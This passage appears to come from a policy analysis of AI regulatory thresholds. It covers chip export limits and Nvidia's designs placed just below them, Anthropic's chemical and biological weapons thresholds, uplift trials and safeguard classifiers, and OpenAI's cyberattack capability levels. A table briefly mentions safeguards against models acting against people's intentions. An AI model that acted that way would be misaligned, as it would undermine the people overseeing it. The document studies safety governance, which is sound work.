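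Biology is the clearest such case. At the prices above, Evo 2's final training run would cost about $3 million, so a billion-dollar spending test would not cover a small organization that built a similar model. The executive order's biological threshold would have covered Evo 2, but none of the state laws has an equivalent. These laws might not cover even a biological model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because they apply only to foundation models, which must be trained on a broad dataset and designed for generality.

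## Chip export limits and products designed to fall just under them

The US state laws give developers fairly little reason to stay below 10^26 operations, since exceeding that threshold mostly adds paperwork. US limits on exporting AI chips to China give chip makers a much stronger reason to stay below them, because for most of the period since 2022, a company whose chip exceeded the limits could expect to lose the Chinese market for it. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, has repeatedly designed products that fall just within the limits, and these products are the clearest evidence so far of how companies respond to an AI threshold.

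### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, now relies mainly on two quantities. Total processing performance, or TPP, is

TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bit length of each operation),

where bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works with. Many AI chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by bit length gives both the same score. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations.

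Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the parts of the chip made with modern transistors. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and 800 square millimetres of such area has a performance density of 6.

### The 2022 limits and the A800

The controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It required a licence, which officials would normally refuse, for a chip that both scored 4,800 or more on the measure the Bureau later renamed TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips idle.

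The A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when it came out in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, or 4% above the limit of 4,800. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the other limit. The Bureau was worried about military modernization, weapons design and mass surveillance, but none of these becomes more dangerous at a TPP of 4,800 in particular. Officials seem to have decided which product they wanted to stop and then chosen limits that would catch it.

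Because a chip had to meet both conditions to need a licence, Nvidia only had to get below one of them. It released the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and then the H800, a similarly slowed version of the newer H100. The H800's TPP was about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could still sell it in China without a licence. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

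Adding a second measure can weaken a rule or strengthen it. If a rule covers only products that exceed both limits, a maker can avoid it by reducing whichever specification its customers will miss least. The maker has to hold both down if exceeding either limit is enough. The American state laws are of the first kind, since they apply only when both the compute and revenue tests are met.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

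A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test, as National Law Review notes, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added performance density as an alternative test. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same combined power.

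Suppose a chip has a TPP of 6,400 and an area of 800 square millimetres. If its maker cuts the design into four, each piece has a TPP of 1,600, a third of the main limit, but also a quarter of the area, so its density (TPP divided by area) is still 8. The rule covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it covers all four pieces. To lower the density, the maker would have to spread the same arithmetic over more silicon, which costs money.

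The Bureau also created a band below the main limits. According to Export Compliance Daily, it covers chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The Bureau explained that some chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military uses. The rule also added a licence exception that let exporters of certain chips notify the Bureau in advance instead of applying for a full licence.

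Nvidia then produced the H20. By its published specifications, it performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, about 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled. Its density is therefore only 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold, which was meant to catch small, efficient chips.

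Two smaller Nvidia chips from the same time fall just under other limits. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.14, just under the 3.2 at which the rule would have covered it. The L2 is much denser, at about 5.25, but its TPP is 1,544, just under the limit of 1,600. It is hard to explain three products so close to three different limits unless Nvidia designed them to fit the rule.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
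|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB version) | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 (80 GB version) | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

### Why the H20 mattered although it obeyed the rule

The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but about 20% more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from memory. The 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and the 2022 rule had expressly excluded traffic with this kind of memory from its test of link speed. The Bureau had since dropped that test, so Nvidia could also give the H20 the H100's full-speed links.

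When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory for each new token, and does only about two operations with each. For a single answer, the arithmetic units therefore spend most of their time waiting for data. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. Every token requires the chip to read 70 gigabytes, so the upper limits on speed are

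H100: 3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

H20: 4,000 / 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second.

The chip that the rule allowed is faster at this task than the one it was meant to keep out.

The H20 loses this advantage when a company processes enough users' answers together, because one reading of the parameters then serves all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. On the same simple assumptions, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous answers. This calculation ignores the memory that each conversation takes up, and the H20 also has more memory. In training, a chip processes many tokens each time it reads the parameters, so matching one H100 would take nearly seven H20s.

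The 2023 rule limited what Chinese companies could train with the chips Nvidia could legally sell them, but it barely affected how fast they could run a model for a few users. This gap mattered more as developers shifted computation from training to use, and from pre-training to reinforcement learning, which also uses much of its computation to generate answers.

### From a ban to case-by-case licences

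In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, so officials were in effect now regulating the specifications that Nvidia had kept high. By the summer they had said they would grant licences after all, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

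In December 2025 President Trump went much further, announcing that the government would allow sales of the H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, and AMD's comparable MI325X in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the H20. That is roughly right for arithmetic, but the H200 has only 20% more memory bandwidth.

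The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect on 15 January. Officials now review export applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The new TPP figure is nearly nine times the 2,400 threshold that Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below.

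Introl, a data-centre company, lists the MI325X's TPP as 20,800, within 1% of the limit. That is closer than the H20 was to its own limit, but it isn't bunching, because the regulator fitted the limit to the product. AMD was already selling the chip when officials wrote the rule, and the Bureau names it as an example of what the rule should admit. A product's distance from a threshold doesn't establish which came first, so evidence of bunching must also show either that the threshold came first or that the product's design would make no sense without the rule.

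The 2026 rule also makes it difficult to design another H20. It covers only chips that were already commercially available in the United States, and an exporter has to explain any change to a model's specifications since launch. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, so the limit for a chip made only for China would be zero. An independent American laboratory also has to test samples from each shipment, whereas the 2022 rule used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

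### How the licences worked in practice

By 11 May 2026 the Bureau had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the companies had requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). But in July a senior American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing was restricting imports to encourage its own chip industry, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries under Chinese approvals in August.

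Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but on 17 November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. The Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 20 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he did not anticipate any change in the policy, according to the International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*, so the government was still offering licences for the H200 going into December.

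### Which remedies worked

The lower band cut the TPP of the best Nvidia chip that a Chinese company could buy without a licence from about 15,800 to 2,368, a fall of 85%. Products still bunched just under the limits, but the limits were now lower. A regulator may be satisfied when products bunch at a lower level of what it cares about, but the Bureau cared about more than the arithmetic performance that TPP measures.

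The two extra measures, performance density and memory bandwidth, deal with different problems. Limiting density makes one kind of redesign expensive, but density does not itself indicate danger. Memory bandwidth affects how useful a chip is for running a model, so limiting it covers a route to harm that TPP misses. A measure like memory bandwidth is probably more useful, but the regulator has to know which specification matters, and that changed between 2022 and 2025 as developers changed how they used chips.

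Case-by-case licensing lets officials consider the buyer and the quantity, which can't be determined from a chip's specifications. It also fits Kaplow's argument about rules and standards better than one might expect. The 21 applications covered an average of more than 160,000 chips each, so reviewing each application carefully takes very little work per chip.

But the quality of the decisions then depends on the people making them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the Bureau's head pressed staff to speed up approvals. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, the New York Times visited the listed address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building. Eastland and Ford note in *US approved AI chip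 sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent was approved for 150,000 chips, although the Pentagon had put it on a list of companies linked to the Chinese military in January 2025. A fixed limit would have treated Tencent like every other buyer, but it would not have relied on case-by-case decisions that staff could be pressed to rush.

### A limit on rented computing

None of these product limits caps how much computing power a country can obtain, because a buyer can add more chips. A Chinese company could also rent chips that it wasn't allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served customers in China.

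A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 therefore sets a threshold for the combined performance of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100s or H200s.

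At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If the chips achieved 40% of that, they would need nearly 13 months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations, but only about four months to match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. So a data centre just below the limit could still train a strong model, though it would take longer.

A company could try to avoid the limit by splitting the work among several data centres, each with 700 chips, but the rule adds sites together if they are networked to share work as a unified whole. Separate sites with separate customers would presumably each get their own allowance, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether their sites might count as linked. It is too early to know whether companies will stay just under this limit as they did with the others.

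### What this shows about lines on models

Chip makers can hit a target precisely. Nvidia could disable parts of a finished design, set the speed of its links, and know its exact total processing performance (TPP) before selling any chips. It could sell the same design in large numbers, so the cost of the redesign hardly mattered.

A developer planning a training run has less control than a chipmaker. It can stop at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, but it then usually has to sell a weaker model everywhere, not only where the threshold applies. It also gains less by staying below the threshold. A developer just under 10^25 operations in Europe avoids some testing and reporting, while Nvidia kept access to a market worth billions of dollars by designing chips just under the export limits.

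Still, model developers could use a strategy fairly close to the one behind the H20. Nvidia cut the specification that the rule measured and kept or raised the ones customers needed for running models. A developer could limit pre-training compute and rely instead on distillation and long reasoning at the point of use, which the European compute total largely leaves out.

It would be hard to prove that a developer had limited its training compute to stay under a threshold. The H20's purpose is plain from its design, because nobody would normally disable most of the arithmetic capacity of an expensive chip, but developers have every reason to save training compute anyway. DeepSeek-V3 stayed well below the European threshold, but the high cost of compute and DeepSeek's limited access to chips explain that well enough. A developer trying to stay just under the threshold would presumably have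 come much closer to it.

A regulator could look for an unusual number of models just below 10^25 FLOP and a shortage just above it, as Kleven and Waseem did with Pakistani incomes. It would need training compute totals from developers below the threshold, who don't have to notify anyone. The totals would also have to be precise, because the 30% error that the European Commission allows would hide a margin as small as the H20's 1.3%.

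## Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons assistance

A chip's specifications list its processing performance, but developers have to run tests to estimate how much a language model could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set thresholds on this ability and tested for it under its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original idea as if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model could do a stated dangerous thing.

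### From CBRN-3 to CB-1 and CB-2

Until February 2026, Anthropic's main weapons threshold was CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) applied this threshold to any model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A model that reached it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The deployment safeguards must withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model, and the security safeguards must protect its weights from theft by criminals, terrorists and most other attackers outside governments. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, applied to models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

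Two new thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, have since replaced these. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines CB-1 much like CBRN-3, but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

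| Threshold | Who the model would help | Safeguards Anthropic attaches |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | People with basic technical training | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Moderately resourced state programmes | ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet specified |
| CB-1 (known weapons) | People with basic technical training | ASL-3 protections, maintained or improved |
| CB-2 (novel weapons) | Well-resourced teams that lack a world-leading specialist | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on the most worrying threats |

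This kind of help is called uplift, meaning how much more successful a person is with the model than without it. Anthropic measures it against the tools available in 2023. Unlike the European definition of "high impact", this baseline doesn't change when better models come out. However, nobody can give a test subject the internet of 2023, and Anthropic concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

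### How the number of capable people grows

Anthropic justified CBRN-3 by arguing that such a model "could greatly increase the number of actors who could cause this sort of damage". It saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains the focus on biology. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and laboratory materials have become cheaper and easier to get, so lack of know-how now makes up more of the remaining barrier. A good enough model might help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process, which a website can't do.

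This hazard mechanism is much more specific than the one behind 10^25 operations, but it doesn't imply that the hazard changes abruptly at the threshold. Suppose 10,000 people have the training to carry out some attack, and each step down in training multiplies the number of people by ten. A model that makes up for one missing step brings the number to 100,000, and one that makes up for three brings it to 10 million. If one person in a million would try, the three-step model raises the expected number of capable attackers from 0.01 to 10. The rise is very steep, but each step multiplies the danger by the same factor, so there is no special jump at an undergraduate degree, which is just an easily recognized level of training.

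A sharper change is possible if almost everyone fails at one step in the process. Suppose a novice has a 95% chance of getting each of eight steps right and a 1% chance of getting one other step right. The chance of finishing is 0.95^8 × 0.01, or about 0.7%. A model that guarantees success on the eight easier steps raises this only to 1%, whereas a model that raises the chance of success on the hard step to 50% raises it to about 33%. Anthropic says that the relevant processes often have one or more such bottlenecks.

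However, different people lack different skills, so improving models would remove obstacles for different people at different times, and the total hazard would again rise fairly smoothly. It would jump sharply only if nearly everyone were held back by lacking the same skill. Hands-on laboratory skill is the obvious candidate, but Anthropic says it is unsure how much that matters compared with theoretical knowledge.

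The mechanism is therefore a good reason to set a threshold somewhere on a steep slope, but it doesn't show where it should be. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic admits that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a confidential list of the capabilities that would lead it to act. Anthropic has obvious reasons not to publish that list, but without it outsiders can't tell how much help counts as "significant". In Kaplow's terms, the public threshold is a standard, and Anthropic decides what the threshold requires when it judges each model.

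### Safeguards before an answer

In May 2025 Anthropic used ASL-3 safeguards for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic either to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold or to treat it as having crossed the threshold.

Anthropic reports its tests of Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in a system card, which distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test covers something a dangerous model would certainly be able to do, so a model that fails it is probably safe. A rule-in test is much harder, often involves human participants, and is meant to show that a model is dangerous. If a model passes the rule-out tests but hasn't passed a rule-in test, Anthropic doesn't know which side of the threshold it is on.

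Better models make that middle region larger. One rule-out test was a set of virology questions on which experts averaged 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that Anthropic had released with ordinary safeguards, scored higher than the experts, so the test could no longer rule anything out. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that most public multiple-choice tests in this area saturated quickly and that models now score well above experts on them.

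Anthropic had set three scoring zones for another two tests, both long practical tasks. A score below 50% would rule the threshold out, a score above 80% would count towards ruling it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, in the middle zone both times, yet Anthropic released it with only the baseline ASL-2 safeguards. It relied on other evidence, including experts from the consultancy Deloitte, who found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. Anthropic may well have been right, but the decision shows that it didn't automatically treat a middling score as a failure to rule out the danger.

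Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to use the stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary, to be ready and to start improving them. The report adds that Anthropic might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also monitored conversations afterwards, paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and exempted vetted organizations whose legitimate work the classifiers would obstruct. For other users, the classifiers wrongly blocked some questions and required a moderate amount of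 extra computation.

### The uplift trial

The system card also reports a trial with people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, credits only Anthropic with running one.

Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people. The control group could use only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

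| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had determined that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold.

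The caution was justified, because a trial this small can't measure the ratio precisely. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have been exactly 2.8. The group had about nine people, so if the ± 13 is a standard deviation, its average has a standard error of about 4 points, which is well above the 2.5-point difference.

The upper mark's fivefold ratio was impossible to reach in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been only four times that. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the groups' scores, the raw uplift mark was also impossible to reach, since it would have required a score of 105%. On that reading, no result could have ruled the threshold in, and the trial could only help rule it out or leave the question open.

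The marks at least look calculated, since nobody would choose 2.8 for its prominence, as legislators may have chosen 10^25. Anthropic attributes the marks to its threat analysis and says its best estimates of how test results translate into real uplift come from a probabilistic model. It hasn't published enough of that analysis for an outsider to check whether 2.8 should have been 2 or 4.

A score of 63% also does not mean that a plan has a 63% chance of working. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4. Anthropic calls written trials substantially weaker proxies for the real situation, in which an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill. The trial is good evidence that Opus 4 could help untrained people write much better plans, but it did not test whether they could carry them out.

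### A trial in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested that more directly, in a randomised trial with 153 novices who did physical laboratory work. Some had access to language models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The result counts against the idea that models of that generation turned novices into competent laboratory workers. But so few people finished in either group that the trial couldn't measure the effect precisely. A standard calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two completion rates. That range includes both a large drop in the completion rate and a doubling of it, but a fivefold increase is hard to reconcile with the data.

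Anthropic had run a smaller laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight participants and fairly basic procedures. It saw no uplift there either, but in this case because everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, may be less of a barrier than many experts believe. In Hong's trial, about 94% of participants failed to finish, which suggests that the barrier is substantial for a more demanding sequence of procedures.

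The written and laboratory trials are compatible, because models can greatly improve planning while laboratory skill still stops most people. If so, laboratory skill may be a shared bottleneck, and the hazard could jump if it were removed. Scores on written plans would rise well before the danger did, so the written trial would be a useful early warning but a poor measure of present risk.

Neither trial reproduces the situation CBRN-3 describes, in which people have funding and up to a year to work. Hong's result also provides little evidence about later models, and even less about CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams of trained scientists.

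### Alert thresholds as safety margins

One way to deal with uncertain tests is to act before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose serious danger without further safeguards, and sets test alert thresholds below those levels to allow for measurement error.

Suppose a true score of 60 is critical, and test results typically fall about 5 points above or below the true score (a standard deviation of 5). If the company acts only on results of 60 or more, it will miss a model exactly at the critical level half the time. Setting an alert at 50 reduces that to about 2% of the time, but a model whose true score is 50, well short of critical, will then set off the alert half the time.

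The margin also has to cover progress between tests. If scores rise by 2 points a month and the company tests every six months, a model could gain 12 points before the next test, so the alert would have to be set at 38. Testing more often shrinks this part of the margin but leaves less time for each test. Anthropic found that a three-month schedule pushed its teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones, so it lengthened the interval to six months.

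Anthropic's first policy required its evaluations to leave a fixed sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more operations. Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. Version 2.2 instead required Anthropic to reassess a model fully after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements, and to judge whether the model was "sufficiently" far from the threshold. Although the policy's thresholds were about capabilities, Anthropic still used compute to help decide which models needed a full assessment.

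*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to build in adequate margins and to err on the side of safety when data are scarce. If a company sets a margin in advance, outsiders can check whether the company respected it. But setting a margin in advance isn't always the more cautious choice. If Anthropic had treated 2.8 as a fixed alert threshold for its uplift trial, Opus 4 would not have reached it.

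### Who bears the doubt

Anthropic noted in version 2.2 that there might be a substantial period in which tests don't show that a model is close to a threshold but the company still can't rule it out. During that period, a developer that has to prove its model is safe will sometimes pay for safeguards it doesn't need. But if the public or a regulator has to prove that the model is dangerous, people will sometimes be exposed to a hazard that nobody has demonstrated.

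Let p be the chance that the model is over the threshold, B the harm a safeguard would prevent if it is, and F the cost of the safeguard. The safeguard is worth having when

p × B > F.

Suppose B is $10 billion and a set of classifiers costs $20 million (all figures here are invented). The classifiers are then worth having whenever p is above 0.2%, so a company should apply them on mere suspicion. If the only adequate response is to delay the model at a cost of $2 billion, p has to be above 20%. Putting the burden on the developer therefore makes sense when safeguards are cheap, but is harder to justify as they become more expensive. This largely explains why Anthropic could accept the burden for Opus 4, where it had classifiers ready, and later withdrew from a general promise to stop.

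The weak point in this arrangement is that the developer estimates p and also gains from a low estimate. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision. They then had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, but only 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

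### Crossing CB-1 and redefining CB-2

For later models, the doubt about the lower threshold has mostly gone. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's threat models, the company concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, had likely crossed CB-1, partly because it could save even experts substantial time.

This had a limited effect because Anthropic already had the corresponding safeguards. CB-1 is now a minimum standard for the company's strongest models, and the more important decisions concern CB-2.

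In version 3.3 of the policy, from May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, which summarizes the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the earlier text focused on assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, whereas the new text requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists from start to finish. In the card, Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a change of substance.

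The new wording is more precise because it specifies the scarce resource and roughly how many people have it, but it also appears harder to meet. For example, a model might cut a competent team's development time from four years to one but leave two problems that only a leading specialist could solve. That model would arguably meet the old description, since it clearly assisted the team, but not the new one, since it did not replace the specialist. It might still be very dangerous, because a team that needs a specialist for two problems will find one more easily than a team that needs a specialist for everything.

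The word "substitute" has a good rationale. If specialists are the main barrier to novel weapons, the hazard should rise most steeply at the point where teams no longer need them, and that point is a better threshold than an unspecified amount of "assistance". But substitution is hard to test for, because a trial would need well-funded teams of trained scientists to work for months on a problem that no one should solve. CB-2 is therefore likely to depend on expert judgement even more than CB-1 did.

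### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed what a threshold commits the company to. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 still had strong provisions of this kind. If Anthropic lacked the required security and had no adequate interim measures, it had to delete the model's weights and could not train a comparable or stronger model until the security was in place.

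Anthropic now separates the steps it plans to take whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It presents thresholds alongside both, but says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It no longer lists safeguards for future levels, because it found such lists too rigid, and instead asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. In place of the old commitments, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

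Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on all developers, and if only the careful ones stop, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. This argument is somewhat persuasive for weapons assistance. If four companies have equally helpful models, and three block 95% of dangerous requests while the fourth blocks none, an attacker who can choose will use the fourth. The other three companies' safeguards then prevent very little, and a pause by one of them would prevent hardly anything more.

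In the same example, however, if only Anthropic's model can supply the missing expertise, its safeguards protect against nearly all of the added danger. Anthropic recognizes this by committing to delay development and deployment as needed when it has a significant lead. But in version 3.4 of the policy, that commitment applies only to "highly capable" models, which are defined by the threshold for automating AI research. It would not apply to a model that was the first in the world to cross CB-2 but had not crossed the research threshold. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

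Stelling and colleagues had already raised the main objection to this approach in their review of the earlier policies. When companies measure their risk relative to competitors, standards can weaken across the industry, because each company can use the others' inaction to justify its own. They also complained that discretionary language makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. That complaint applies to "significant lead", since Anthropic decides whether it has one. The wording also matters legally, because California can't hold a company to a promise that its published framework no longer contains.

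In Anthropic's defense, its risk reports must discuss both the absolute level of risk and the company's own contribution to it. If a comparison with competitors is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. The old promise was also less firm than it sounded, because a footnote to version 2.2 let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. An honest conditional commitment may be more useful than an absolute one that the company would abandon under pressure.

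The critics' case is strongest at CB-2. Anthropic used to expect that its upper weapons threshold would require ASL-4 safeguards, but for CB-2 it now promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. In the same table, it recommends a higher standard for the industry, with protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat and security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic could therefore release a model that had crossed CB-2 even if its safeguards were weaker than Anthropic believes the danger calls for. The policy would not automatically require outside experts to review that decision, because mandatory external review, like the commitment to delay, applies only to models that cross the AI research threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases.

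## OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for cyberattack capability

A company can test a model's hacking ability by giving it a copy of a real web browser and seeing whether it breaks in, but nobody can responsibly build a biological weapon to test a model's advice. One would therefore expect cyberattack thresholds to be easier to apply than CB-1 or CB-2. OpenAI has two cyberattack thresholds, called High and Critical, and in 2026 it placed models at both.

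### What the two levels mean

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in damage, less than a hundredth of OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI classifies a model as High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The model might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful software flaws and ways to exploit them.

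The Critical threshold is much higher. A model meets it if, with the right tools and no human help, it can find and write working zero-day exploits, up to the most serious kind, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model also meets the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target.

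OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. These thresholds are defined by the harm a model could enable, whereas lawmakers never clearly said what harm they expected from models trained with 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

| Level | During development | Before deployment |
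|---|---|---|
| High | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard | Safeguards against misuse before outside release, and against misaligned behaviour (acting against people's intentions) before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Until it has specified a Critical standard, OpenAI must "halt further development" | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of the planned release |

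A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, considers test scores when assessing a model's level, but makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement. The company's leadership has the final say. Under the stricter original version, published in 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Under the current version, OpenAI can release even a Critical model if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

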